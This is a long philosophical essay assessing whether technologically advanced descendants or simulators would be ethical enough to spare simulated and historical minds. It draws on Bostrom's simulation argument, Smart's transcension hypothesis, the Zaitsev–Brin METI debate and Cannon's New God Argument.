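# Transcension and the Ethics of Advanced Descendants: Would They Spare Simulated and Historical Minds?

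## What does the optimistic view claim, and who holds it?

Some futurists and philosophers expect civilisations far more advanced than ours to be more ethical too. Such civilisations would also have enormous computing power, so keeping a simulated person alive, or a whole simulated world running, might take only a tiny fraction of it. On this view, if we live in a computer simulation, those running it would probably not switch us off, because they would care about us and could easily spare us. The same reasoning extends to people who died long ago, if advanced descendants ever learn how to reconstruct them.

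"The optimistic view" is a convenient name for the position that technologically advanced descendants would probably be ethically better than us and would not destroy simulated or historical minds. Historical minds are those of people who lived in the past, including those now dead. No single work sets out the whole view. Bioethicists have long debated enhancing individual people but, as *Enhancing a Person, Enhancing a Civilization* (2017) points out, they have written far less about the consequences across generations or on a cosmic scale. The parts of the view come from several other literatures, of which the one on simulations is the best developed.

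### The simulation argument

Philosophers take seriously the worry that somebody could switch us off mainly because of Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) suggested that later generations might use very powerful computers to run ancestor simulations, which are simulations of their own past, or of variants of it, detailed enough that the people inside are conscious. A civilisation able to do this would be posthuman, meaning a successor civilisation, biological or artificial, with most of the technology that physical law allows. Bostrom puts no date on that stage, and his argument works equally well whether it is decades or hundreds of thousands of years away.

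Bostrom's argument depends on one assumption from the philosophy of mind, that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the computations of a human brain in fine enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses. The general idea, which philosophers call substrate-independence, is that a mind depends on the structure of its processing and could be built from something other than neurons.

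The rest is counting. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to become posthuman, f_I the fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in running ancestor simulations, and N_I the average number of simulations that an interested civilisation runs. For every original history there are then, on average, f_P × f_I × N_I simulated ones, each with about as many people in it. So the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

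f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

where the 1 stands for the original history. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested some illustrative numbers, which Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, quotes: perhaps one in ten unsimulated populations will eventually create at least a thousand simulated ones. That makes the product 100, and simulated people come to 100/101 of the total, about 99%. They stay in the majority unless f_P × f_I falls below 1/N_I. Bostrom expects N_I to be huge, since on his estimate one planet-sized computer could run the entire mental history of humankind in a second with under a millionth of its capacity.

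At least one of three things must therefore be true:

- Almost no civilisation at our level reaches the posthuman stage.
- Almost no posthuman civilisation runs ancestor simulations.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom uses a modest principle of indifference to get from "almost everyone is simulated" to "we are almost certainly simulated". If x% of people carry some stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects, someone who has never been tested should be x% confident of carrying it. Someone with no evidence about whether they are simulated should reason the same way.

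The argument does not show which of the three is true. Bostrom's paper recommended dividing confidence roughly evenly among them. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, says there is a "substantial probability" that we are simulated but declines to give a figure. Chalmers puts it at 25% or so at least, whereas Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, says 0.1% to 1%.

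The possibility that posthumans abstain matters a good deal for the optimistic view, because one reason to abstain is ethical. Bostrom speculates that advanced civilisations might all come to recognise a prohibition on ancestor simulations, given the suffering of the people inside them. He is not convinced. We tend to regard the existence of the human race as a great good, so it is unclear that creating another one would be wrong. And a shared moral opinion would not suffice, since every civilisation would also have to enforce the ban on its own members. (Posthumans might also just lose interest, if simulations taught them nothing and they had more efficient ways of enjoying themselves.)

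This poses a slight problem for optimists. Descendants good enough to refuse to simulate a history like ours would have no simulated ancestors to spare. If we do have simulators, they belong to civilisations that did not refuse, or are individuals whom nobody stopped. Whether they would spare us depends on their own character, which may not be typical of advanced beings.

Termination here means permanently ending a simulation, as opposed to pausing it or storing its state. Schwitzgebel points out that a simulator might pause us without our realising it, copy our world, or rewind it to a save point and run it again with changes. In his original paper, Bostrom argues that if simulating even one posthuman civilisation takes too much computing power, our simulators will probably end our simulation once we get close to that stage ourselves. He adds a qualification in the FAQ that favours the optimistic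 view. Simulators could end a civilisation that uses too much computing power without necessarily ending the individuals in it, whom they might presumably keep in some other form.

### What "transcension" means

The word "transcension" is used in two senses in discussions of these questions. The technical sense comes from the futurist John Smart, who first proposed the idea in 2002, according to *Episode 3 The Transcension Hypothesis* (Williams, 2022). Smart conjectures that advanced civilisations move into ever smaller, denser and more computationally powerful domains rather than spreading outward into space, and end up somewhere resembling a black hole. His paper *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) offers this as a possible solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations.

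The looser sense comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who borrowed the word from Smart and from a novel by Damien Broderick. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) uses it for the point at which technology brings about "a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind". Goertzel wanted something weaker than the Singularity, the idea that technological progress will become too fast for humans to follow. His transcension could arrive slowly, perhaps in 10,000 years, and need not involve small or dense places. It can also go well or badly, which is why his title specifies a positive one. Broderick's novel imagines a fairly kind version, in which the AI that rules the Earth decides that maintaining human lives does not fit its other goals, so it uploads everyone into digital form, where it can more easily keep them safe and help them develop.

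Smart's sense is the stricter of the two, and "transcension" without qualification will mean the inward move.

The claim that advanced civilisations turn inward is separate from the claim that they become good, since a civilisation could compress itself into a black hole and remain cruel. The abstract of *The transcension hypothesis* contains an ethical rule, but it concerns one-way messages and probes, not the treatment of ancestors. Mature civilisations might renounce such contact because it would make the recipients less diverse. Smart makes the claim about goodness in a 2021 essay for the website Centauri Dreams. He expects postbiological life to be "more ethical, empathic, and more self-constrained" than biological life could be, but concedes that there "is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs."

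### The argument, premise by premise

Assembled from its scattered parts, the optimistic argument has four premises.

1. Technologically advanced civilisations become ethically better than ours.
2. Their concern reaches simulated and historical minds.
3. Sparing those minds costs them a trivial share of their resources.
4. An agent that cares about certain minds and can spare them cheaply will do so.

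The conclusion is that advanced descendants are unlikely to destroy simulated or historical minds.

The argument is a prediction about what our descendants will do with the simulations they run, with whatever remains of the dead, and with any of us still alive by then. It is also a guess about our simulators, if we have any. The two are connected if we live in an ancestor simulation, because the people running it would descend from a humanity much like ours.

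The argument needs all four premises to hold, so it is less likely to succeed than any one of them is to be true. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. At 80% each, it is about 41%. These figures are lower bounds on the probability of the conclusion, because simulators might also keep us running for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as curiosity or not having got round to deleting the simulation.

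The first two premises need to stay separate, because a civilisation could be better than ours and still not look after us. Goertzel's essay gives an example. He considers an ethical principle he calls Joyous Growth, under which we should maximise both happiness and growth, where growth means the amount and complexity of pattern in the universe. A civilisation devoted to this principle might well count as an improvement on ours, but Goertzel thinks a universe run on it would not be very likely to keep the human race. The principle even permits painlessly annihilating unhappy or unproductive minds and replacing them with better ones. To block this, he adds a third value, choice, so that beings can refuse to be replaced. But he still weighs choice against happiness and growth, and when two beings' wills conflict, his principle favours the one whose choice produces more happiness and growth.

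So an ethic can be better by a standard that many people might endorse and still leave us unprotected. The protection has to come from premise 2, which is a claim about the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a society counts as mattering morally. Premise 2 also has to mean that the society cares about these particular minds continuing to exist and would not accept equally happy replacements.

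There is also a gap between premises 1 and 4, because premise 1 is about civilisations and premise 4 is about whoever controls the off switch. Bostrom counts a posthuman civilisation as interested in ancestor simulations if at least some individuals in it want to run them and have the resources, so a few hobbyists would be enough. A society can be admirable on average and still contain people who can't be trusted with a planet. Schwitzgebel imagines our simulator as "some foolish adolescent gamer living in their parents' basement". The argument covers such a simulator only if nearly every member of an advanced civilisation is good, or if its laws protect simulated people from the members who are not.

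What counts as "trivial" in premise 3 depends on how much the simulators care about the simulated minds. Running a simulation takes computing power, and ending it may free the simulators from other burdens too. A researcher whose experiment is over may see no benefit in continuing it, however few resources it needs.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

The claim that advanced beings will not destroy us can mean different things. At its weakest, it means only that they will not harm us. The Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev acted on this belief. Smart, who knew him, recalls that from 1999 Zaitsev sent greetings to nearby stars from a radio telescope in Ukraine without asking permission, because he believed that anyone able to receive them would be morally better than us as well as more advanced. The writer David Brin, who debated Zaitsev at a Royal Society conference in 2010, wanted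 an international discussion before anyone sent more.

A stronger promise is that our simulators will keep us running, which does not follow from the promise of no harm. A simulator might believe that deleting a world instantly harms nobody because no one inside would feel it. Keeping us running does not guarantee that we come to no harm either, since people would go on suffering in a simulation that ran for ever with its wars and childhood cancers left in. An argument that termination is unlikely therefore does not show how the simulated people will fare.

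The most ambitious claim is that descendants will restore the dead. This requires more than leaving people alone or keeping a machine switched on, because the descendants must want to bring back particular people and must have or recover enough information to do it. The physicist Frank Tipler has defended a version of this claim since *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989). He holds that a fully detailed simulation of a dead person is that very person, resurrected, as the London Review of Books explains in its review of *The Physics of Immortality*.

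If we are simulated, all three promises matter to us. If we live in an original, unsimulated history, nobody in the far future can switch us off, and those of us who die before such descendants exist can hope only for restoration.

### Who holds the view and who doubts it

Lincoln Cannon comes closest to holding the whole view. He and Joseph West first formulated his argument in 2008, and he has been refining it since. In *New God Argument Version 4.0*, Cannon (2026) argues that if we trust in humanity's future, we should also trust that superhuman civilisations "probably would be more compassionate than we are", and that one of them probably created our world. He says explicitly that this is a case for trust, not a proof. Human compassion is also a low standard, so creators who exceeded it might still not spare us.

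Goertzel warns about Joyous Growth, but he thinks a modest level of compassion is a "universal attractor", a pattern that tends to arise in many different complex systems. In *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall predicts that machines, as the children of our minds, "will grow better and wiser than us". Tipler expects the beings of the far future to be benevolent and to have computing power to spare. In a 1998 mailing-list reply about Tipler's theory, Anders Sandberg joked that the resurrection program "can run as a screensaver on Omega's desktop". Chalmers is a milder optimist. He holds that life in a large and stable simulation would have most of what makes life valuable, which is a view about the worth of such a life more than about the kindness of whoever runs it.

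Bostrom belongs to neither camp, although both rely on his argument. Schwitzgebel, one of the doubters, says that if we are simulated, we exist at the mercy of beings "whose kindness we have little reason to expect". A forum post, *Our Reality: A Simulation Run by a Paperclip Maximizer*, proposes that the simulator is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and that it simulates other civilisations to estimate what rivals it will meet.

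Other doubts have little to do with the simulators' character. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene (2018) warns that simulators may shut down a simulated civilisation that starts running ancestor simulations of its own, because these could overload the computer or spoil the experiment. *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, discusses nested simulations, which are run by people who are themselves simulated, and points out that ours would end if anyone ended one above it. The philosopher David Pearce, on his site HedWeb, questions whether digital computers could be conscious. If they could not, a simulation would contain no conscious minds to spare.

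Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) offers a different kind of reassurance. It responds to the fear that physicists might get us shut down by discovering that we are simulated, arguing that simulators able to build a universe would know about the experiments in advance and could fake the results. This argument relies on the simulators' competence and would hold even if they had no compassion for us.

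Facal agrees with the optimists more than most doubters do. He thinks simulators would probably count us as moral subjects, so he concludes that the amount of evil in our world makes it less likely that we are simulated.

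## Does the transcension hypothesis give a reason to expect ethical descendants?

John Smart predicts that civilisations will move inward, a process he calls transcension. If this also made them good, optimists would have a reason to expect better values in any civilisation that lasts long enough, whatever its history. Smart's writings connect technology to ethics in two places, a rule against sending messages to other civilisations and a theory that networks become more ethical as they become more complex.

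### The inward trend

Smart starts from the observation that technology keeps doing more with less space, time, energy and matter, a trend he calls STEM compression. Centauri Dreams connects the idea to the Barrow scale, which ranks civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate. A civilisation that wants to compute quickly has a reason to move down the scale, because signals travel shorter distances in smaller machines. The scale ends at the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, where known physics no longer applies.

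Smart cites cities and data as evidence. Two thirds of Americans already live on 3% of the country's land, and he expects that share of the population to reach at least 75% by 2100. The world's digital data grows by about 55% a year. He thinks that if such trends continue, we might build something like a black hole within a millennium. Brian, a reader of Smart's 2021 essay, objected that this leaves out half of history, since humans crowded into Hong Kong and Mumbai but also spread to the most remote parts of the planet. Smart mostly agreed, but replied that people who leave cities now take their internet connections with them, so the network keeps getting denser even when the population does not.

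Smart's main explanation for why a civilisation would stop expanding is that it would learn faster at home. Observers orbiting a manufactured black hole could use its gravity as a lens to study the whole galaxy long before any probe had crossed it. He also thinks outer space would become boring, because an advanced civilisation could simulate most of what happens there. But curiosity is only one motive for travel. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a civilisation could do most of its computing at home and still use a few resources to send probes, archives and seed systems to nearby stars as a backup. Smart's hypothesis requires almost every civilisation to decline this option, because a single civilisation that kept expanding could eventually reach the entire galaxy.

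*The transcension hypothesis* presents black holes, where Smart expects the trend to end, as ideal devices for computing, harvesting energy and travelling forward in time. Clocks run slower near a black hole, so someone hovering there would see the distant future arrive quickly. Smart believes that civilisations living there would meet when their black holes merged, which would seem to them to happen almost instantly. Each would have developed in isolation and understood only part of the truth. They would compare what they had learned and perhaps create a new universe. A reader named Mike asked whether anything ever finishes falling into a black hole, given that black holes evaporate in a finite time. Smart agreed that the physics is "anything but clear today".

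### The comparison with a developing embryo

Technological trends often stall, so Smart looks to evolutionary developmental biology, or evo-devo, for a reason to think that this one won't. The field studies how evolution and the growth of organisms shape each other. Smart uses "evolution" for unpredictable, creative processes and "development" for the few that reach the same result every time. Identical twins, for example, differ in many molecular details but still grow up looking alike. Smart thinks that civilisations likewise have very different histories, but that the universe leads them all to the same destination. He calls any that stay in ordinary space "developmental failures" and expects them to be very rare.

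An embryo develops reliably because natural selection has refined its genes over billions of years. A universe could develop in that sense only if it too came from a long line of ancestors. Smart therefore relies on the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that black holes give birth to new universes, so that universes that make more black holes leave more offspring. Nobody has observed another universe. Even if Smolin and Smart are right, selection would favour whatever produced more universes. If civilisations helped by making black holes, selection would favour universes whose civilisations made more of them, whether those civilisations were cruel or gentle.

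Smart (2009), in *Evo Devo Universe?*, calls his framework "speculative philosophy" and distinguishes it from the "legitimate science" of evo-devo biology. The 2012 paper nevertheless predicts that a civilisation's stray radio and television signals will stop as it turns inward, and that astronomers will find an inner ring of the galaxy where living planets are scarcer than elsewhere. Such a ring would be strong evidence for transcension, but we would still know nothing about the character of the civilisations that had left.

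### The rule against one-way messages

The ethical rule in the 2012 paper depends on the expected meeting between civilisations. They are so far apart, and transcend so soon, that they have no time for a conversation and can only send one-way messages or probes. A young civilisation that received an encyclopedia from its elders would presumably adopt much of it. It would then arrive at the meeting knowing roughly what the senders knew, and the senders would find "clones of ourselves", as Smart told one reader. So mature civilisations might come to regard one-way messages as wrong. Smart compares the distances between stars to the separation of follicles as they mature in an ovary.

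This is a version of the zoo hypothesis, the idea that advanced civilisations know about us and deliberately leave us alone, much as wardens leave the animals in a reserve. A civilisation that strictly followed such a rule would not conquer us or warn us about an approaching asteroid.

The rule also fits badly with the relationship between descendants and their ancestors, because it governs dealings between civilisations that grew up apart, and our descendants would belong to the same civilisation as us. Simulators have already interfered with the people they simulate as thoroughly as anyone can, by creating them. If advanced beings follow the rule because they value diversity, they may also want to preserve our particular history, but a stored copy would do that just as well as a running simulation. A simulator with a thousand nearly identical simulations could also delete most of them without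 losing much diversity.

We may not need the rule to explain the silence of the sky, either. *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World* proposes that advanced civilisations have already colonised all typical galaxies, or large parts of them, and that we are a primitive pocket inside one. Instead of strong ethical codes, the proposal assumes that some advanced civilisations are aggressive and others are not, which the paper presents as much more realistic.

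### Zaitsev and Brin

Smart says that the goodness of advanced intelligence was the subtext of Zaitsev's 2010 debate with Brin. The explicit subject was METI (messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence), a term Zaitsev proposed in *The SETI Paradox*. His paradox was that people eagerly listen for signals from other civilisations but dislike the idea of sending any. If every civilisation behaves like that, nobody will ever hear anything. Zaitsev wrote in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that the purpose of METI was to overcome this silence and tell our neighbours that they are not alone.

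Some of Zaitsev's arguments don't depend on his faith in the receivers. According to *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), he held that advanced civilisations can pick up our stray radio signals anyway, so hiding is impossible, and that a species that isolates itself may die out from apathy. He had also considered hostile receivers. *Rationale for METI* (2011) lists a 2008 paper of his on how likely they would be to detect us. But he had little patience with alarm, and his *Sending and Searching for Interstellar Messages* (2007) begins with the physicist Vitaly Ginzburg's remark that nothing is more dangerous than speaking about the danger of communication.

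In *The Dangers of First Contact* (2009), Brin doubted that advanced aliens would be altruistic and asked whether the assumption merely reflected the wishes of a narrow group. He had argued earlier, in *Shouting at the Cosmos* (2006), quoted in Mind Matters (2021), that if aliens are so advanced and altruistic and still choose to stay silent, perhaps we should do likewise for a while, in case they know something we don't. The science writer Keith Cooper also calls selfless alien altruism an "outdated idea" in Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020).

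In *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Brin objects that a small group of radio astronomers resisted international consultation before taking an irreversible step. His objection does not require the aliens to be hostile, and *SETI, METI… and Assessing Risk like Adults* (Brin, 2013) denies that the critics are acting out of fear. Brin and Zaitsev later argued by email, and Zaitsev took Brin's sharp words in good humour, according to a remembrance on Centauri Dreams.

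Neither of them had evidence about how aliens behave, but Brin's case is stronger because it doesn't need any. If we don't know whether the receivers are kind, and can't take a message back, it makes sense to discuss it before sending one. The same caution would apply to anyone who wants to create postbiological successors on the assumption that they will be good. It wouldn't protect us from simulators, who would already know where we are.

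Smart shares Zaitsev's faith in advanced beings, yet Zaitsev's messages would be wrong under Smart's 2012 rule. One of Smart's readers similarly noted that if older civilisations keep quiet because they are good, they can hardly approve of our greetings. Civilisations that followed Smart's rule would be silent, but so would indifferent or extinct ones, and we would also hear nothing if no others had ever existed in the galaxy. The silence is therefore very weak evidence that other civilisations are good.

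### Do networks become kinder as they become more complex?

Smart's 2021 essay argues more directly that complexity leads to kindness. He claims that well-built networks always progress, even as individuals and groups come and go, and that a "largely hidden but ever-growing network ethics and empathy" holds human civilisations together. In his view, the more complex a network is, the better its ethics. He cites Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman on the moral improvement of human societies and extends the argument to postbiological life, which he expects to be smarter and more stable than we are.

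Smart's proposed mechanism is regulation. The parts of a complex system depend on one another, so the system will not last unless something restrains the parts that would exploit the rest. The immune system does this in a body, and Smart thinks ethics and empathy do a similar job in a society. He also likes the self-domestication hypothesis associated with the primatologist Richard Wrangham, according to which humans became gentler partly because groups killed or expelled their most violent members. Mike was sceptical here too, pointing out that even modern societies tend to endanger people like Martin Luther King. Smart's general idea has some merit, though, because millions of strangers could not share a city without a great deal of self-restraint.

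But an immune system protects the body by killing things that don't belong to it. Regulation gives members of a network reasons to treat one another well, but not necessarily outsiders. One reader gave the example of pigs, which we farm even though they can learn to open a door by watching a person do it. Simulated people would be in much the same position. They would have nothing to trade with their simulators and no way to retaliate, so the mutual dependence that Smart's mechanism relies on would be missing.

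Testing whether ethics grows with complexity would also be difficult, because somebody would have to measure both across many networks. A reader named Alex asked Smart what he meant by a network. Smart said this "may be difficult to answer well today" and offered life on Earth as an example, with its constant communication and feedback at every scale. Alex then observed that a maturing brain loses connections, so its complexity seems to fall with age. Smart conceded the point and said he had been referring to regulatory stability, "a different concept". This is a significant retreat, because the essay ties ethics to complexity, and a network can be stable but unethical, as in a tyranny.

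The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, in the opening chapter of Dick and Lupisella's *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), offers a measure of complexity based on the density of energy in a system, which he says rises from stars to living things to societies. But this measure doesn't show how ethically a system uses its energy, since a prison and a hospital can draw the same power. In *Our Cosmic Heritage*, Chaisson believes that cosmic evolution mandates a global ethics, but he presents this as a personal credo and calls cosmic evolution his religion. In their introduction to *Cosmos and Culture*, which also contains Smart's 2009 chapter, Dick and Lupisella say that the study of social evolution has lacked a robust theory.

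Alex also raised the fall of Rome, after which travel and trade became harder and western Europe took more than a millennium to recover. Smart answered that the network survived. He said that Benedictine monks spread useful crafts, water wheels multiplied, and scientific learning moved to the Middle East. The network, he says, is "almost always progressing somewhere". That may be true, but if any place that is doing well can be called the leading edge, no collapse could count against the theory. The optimistic view also depends on people being protected in the places that collapse.

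Smart's comparison with growing organisms gives little reason to expect ethical descendants. He is right that adults are more predictable than children, but a full-grown tiger is also more predictable than a cub, so predictability isn't evidence of good values. Another reader, David, suggested that complexity might well constrain behaviour, but said that arguing the constraints represent "good" is "something else entirely". Smart called this a great point.

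Organisms also develop partly by discarding their own cells, and Smart accepts this part of the analogy. In one reply he equates the good with "general network adaptiveness", which results from a network repeatedly discarding its less fit parts. He regards mass extinctions as catalysts, because the surviving forms of life diversified faster afterwards. A civilisation with these values could delete a simulated world without guilt if doing so made the network as a whole more adaptive.

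Smart doesn't expect every advanced being to be good. He thinks that most shared values will hold only for a majority, and that well-built networks will police the rest. This is more believable than universal goodness, but it means that restraining a badly behaved simulator depends on that policing.

Smart doesn't claim to have shown that any of this is true. He admits that little science bears on these beliefs, and he told Alex that it will take a new kind of mathematics to describe how networks become more stable and, in his view, more ethical. He expects biology and the study of complex networks to supply that mathematics in the coming decades. Until they do, the network theory adds little to the historical evidence he borrows from Pinker and Bregman.

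### Would they leave us where we are?

Turning inward might still protect the people left behind almost as well as kindness would. Descendants who moved into a black hole and never came back would have few occasions to harm anyone outside, even if they weren't kind.

If we are simulated, the simulators' absence from the ordinary universe would not protect us, because our world would be running on their computers, wherever they had taken them. Denser computers would let them run more simulations, but they could still shut those simulations down. Smart also predicts that the ordinary universe will seem "simple, boring, senescent, and unaware" next to the transcended civilisations. Beings who see it that way may not bother to simulate their ancestors, or may lose interest partway through.

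If we live in an original history, the worry is about raw materials. A black hole with the mass of the Earth would be less than two centimetres across, but a civilisation building one would still need a source of that mass. Smart predicts that within a few decades astronomers will see Earth-like planets "winking out" and turning into something that looks to us like a black hole. Anyone still living on such a planet would presumably have to go with it or die. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a review that classes Smart's idea with other "transcendence" hypotheses, includes the warning that a transcending event might look catastrophic from the outside.

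A civilisation that prizes density would gain little from the matter in our bodies, since all living humans together make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. The Sun is about 330,000 times as massive as the Earth, so there is far more material elsewhere in the solar system. Smart also expects advanced machines to depend less on resources than biological life does. But people need a planet with air and sunlight, so sparing them where they are means leaving the whole Earth alone. The better a civilisation becomes at computing with matter, the more computation it gives up by leaving a planet as rock. Smart's civilisations also stay at home because travel is slow, which gives them a reason to start with the closest matter.

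Smart thinks we will probably choose, increasingly, to merge with postbiological life. If so, few people might still need the planet. Those who refused to merge would have a home only as long as their descendants chose to leave them one.

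## Does surviving powerful technology require compassion?

Smart expects complexity to make civilisations kinder. Other optimists reach a similar conclusion by considering weapons. They argue that weapons become more destructive and easier to obtain while defences fall behind, until a small group, or even one person, can destroy an entire civilisation. The civilisation then lasts only as long as everyone with that power chooses not to use it, so violent civilisations don't survive long. Any civilisation that has lived with such technology for a million years must consist of beings who restrain themselves, and such beings would presumably be gentle with us.

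This survival argument supports the first premise of the optimistic view, that advanced civilisations become ethically better than ours. Unlike Smart's theory, it would work even if no civilisation ever improved, as long as the cruel ones destroyed themselves and the kind ones survived.

### An argument about aliens

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the survival argument to calm fears about extraterrestrials. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he calls it pointless to worry that an advanced civilisation might be malevolent, because its long survival probably means "they have learned to live with themselves and others". He suggests that our fears come from guilt about ravaging civilisations only slightly more backward than ours.

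That last remark weakens his argument. Many of the societies that ravaged weaker ones survived, and some grew rich by doing it. They had learned to live only with others who could fight back.

Sagan was less confident elsewhere. In *Who Speaks for Earth?*, an episode of his television series *Cosmos*, he describes a dream in which some civilisations promptly destroy themselves with their technology and others learn to live with it. In *The Cosmic Connection*, Sagan (1973) traced human loyalty from tribes of ten or twenty relatives up to the nation-state. He thought the group had grown at each stage because people needed to cooperate in hunting, farming and building cities. Loyalty to all of humanity might come next, but the trend was "agonizingly slow", and he doubted we would get there before destroying ourselves. He also wanted us to respect spiders and salamanders, but he observed that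 the few animals we do care for are useful to us or flatter us. He therefore explains why people came to care about partners they needed, but only recommends caring about creatures nobody needs.

Guillermo Lemarchand, of the Argentine Institute of Radio Astronomy, argues in *Speculations on the First Contact* that superior technology combined with inferior morals is "dynamically unstable". He gives humanity between 30 and a thousand years unless it changes its ways. He draws partly on Lewis Richardson's study of deadly quarrels between 1820 and 1945, from single murders to world wars. Richardson found a regular mathematical relationship in which deadlier quarrels were rarer. If that pattern continues up to an event that kills everyone, we can expect one within a thousand years, and Lemarchand shortens this to about a hundred to allow for nuclear and biological weapons. But the deadliest event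 in the data, the Second World War, killed roughly 3% of the people then alive, so the data are very weak evidence about events thirty times worse.

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, are more cautious. They agree that refusing to cooperate is risky and that uncooperative civilisations may have shorter lives. But they also point out that any aliens we met would probably be far stronger than us, so the outcome would depend on what the aliens wanted. Their harmful scenarios include even aliens who value everyone's interests equally, because such aliens might conclude that they could use our resources better than we do.

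### Cannon's version

Lincoln Cannon has turned the survival argument into a formal deduction, the Compassion Argument, which forms half of his New God Argument. In version 4.0, from July 2026, Cannon sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Our civilisation probably will not go extinct before it becomes superhuman.
2. Either we probably will go extinct first, or as a superhuman civilisation we probably will centralise power, or superhuman civilisations probably would be more compassionate than we are.
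3. As a superhuman civilisation, we probably will decentralise power.
4. Therefore superhuman civilisations probably would be more compassionate than we are.

Cannon calls the second possibility in premise 2 the Singleton Hypothesis. A singleton is a world order with a single top-level decision-maker that no rival can check.

The argument works by elimination, as when someone who knows their keys are in the coat, the car or the kitchen rules out the first two. The philosopher Marek Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, examines a small complication with the word "probably" in an earlier version of the argument. He cites survey research in which people took the word to mean anything from 45% to 85%. If 45% is enough, an event and its opposite can both be probable, so assuming that we probably will decentralise no longer rules out that we probably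 won't. The deduction is valid if "probably" means more than 50%. Cannon (2025), in *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument*, accepts this clarification as true and important but says it does not damage the argument, and he is right.

The conclusion depends heavily on premise 2, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that of 100 civilisations at our level, 40 go extinct and 60 become superhuman. Of those 60, 25 centralise power and 35 don't. Premises 1 and 3 are then both true of a typical civilisation, since 60% survive and 58% of the survivors decentralise. If all 35 decentralised civilisations are more compassionate than ours, the conclusion is also true. But suppose only 20 of them are, and the other 15 survive some other way, which premise 2 has to rule out. If the 25 centralised civilisations aren't more compassionate either, only a third of superhuman civilisations are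 more compassionate than ours, and the conclusion is false.

Cannon excludes them because, he argues, a superhuman civilisation with decentralised power would depend on cooperation so extensive as to be "practically indistinguishable from compassion". For premises 1 and 3, he mainly gives practical and moral reasons to trust that they are true, and even to make them true. In 2010 he compared this attitude to wanting a chair, not finding one and building it. The attitude makes sense for our own future, which we can influence. But if we have simulators, their history is already settled, and our trust can't make them kinder.

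The other half of the New God Argument, the Creation Argument, has the same structure. Either we will probably go extinct, or we will probably not create many worlds that emulate our history if we become a superhuman civilisation, or a superhuman civilisation probably created our world. The argument generalises Bostrom's simulation argument to any method of making worlds. Cannon assumes that we will survive and create many such worlds, and concludes that a superhuman civilisation probably created ours.

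Wójtowicz considers this circular because it makes superhumanity both our descendant and our creator. Cannon replies that these are different instances of superhumanity, one before us and one after. His reply works, since a person can likewise have parents and later become a parent without any circularity.

A more serious problem arises when Cannon combines the two conclusions. Even if both are true, it does not follow that the civilisation that created our world is probably compassionate. Imagine 100 superhuman civilisations, of which 60 are more compassionate than ours and 55 create worlds. As few as 15 might belong to both groups. In that case, if each creator made the same number of worlds, an inhabitant of one would have only a 27% chance of having a compassionate creator. Such a small overlap could easily occur if compassion makes civilisations reluctant to simulate a history like ours.

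### From weapons to power

Cannon and Joseph West originally based the argument on weapons. Their 2010 version assumed that posthumans had probably increased faster in destructive than in defensive capacity, and concluded that posthumans were probably more benevolent than us. In *Theological Implications of the New God Argument*, Cannon (2010) notes that humans took millions of years to get from the first spears to gunpowder, but less than another thousand to get from gunpowder to using a nuclear weapon in war. Defences didn't keep up. Shields were too small, walls fell to gunpowder, and oceans gave little protection from intercontinental missiles. Decades after nuclear weapons were invented, we still have no practical defence against a nuclear explosion. Cannon infers that we have survived because of benevolence, at least "among the empowered and on the whole", and that we will need more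 of it as the gap between destructive and defensive capacity widens.

Luck or fear could also explain why a civilisation survives. Only survivors can ask the question, so we would be here asking it even if luck, rather than benevolence, had saved us.

Later versions moved away from weapons. Version 3.2 specified decentralised destructive capacity, meaning capacity held by many separate parties. Cannon (2016), in *New God Argument Version 3.3*, still argues that humanity will stagnate or destroy itself unless its compassion grows along with this capacity. Version 3.4 replaced destructive capacity with power in general. Wójtowicz, who studied a version that still referred to destructive capacity, finds an increase in such capacity very realistic but calls the justification for inferring compassion from this increase "hardly convincing".

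Cannon describes the old versions as weaker special cases of the new one, but the 2010 version explicitly allowed that posthumans might not be benevolent if their defences had kept pace with their weapons. Version 4.0 adds an exception for singletons but drops the one for good defences, which leaves it open to an objection that the original avoided.

### Three ways to survive without it

In *Blockchain Defenses Against the Singleton* (2024), Cannon himself calls singletons "the greatest threat to the future of humanity". A sufficiently powerful ruler could take dangerous technology away from everyone else and keep order indefinitely without needing to care about anybody. Version 4.0 sets this possibility aside by assuming that power will probably be decentralised, so its argument depends on that assumption.

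The survival argument itself gives us some reason to doubt that surviving powerful technology requires compassion. Suppose that 100 civilisations develop weapons that any small group could use to kill everyone. Fifty form singletons, and 30 of those survive. Of the other 50, only 10 become restrained enough to survive. Three quarters of the survivors are then singletons, although only half of the original civilisations were. These numbers are made up, but the deadlier it is to leave such weapons in many hands, the larger the share of survivors that will have taken them away. So the more dangerous optimists think decentralised power is, the more they should expect survivors to be centralised.

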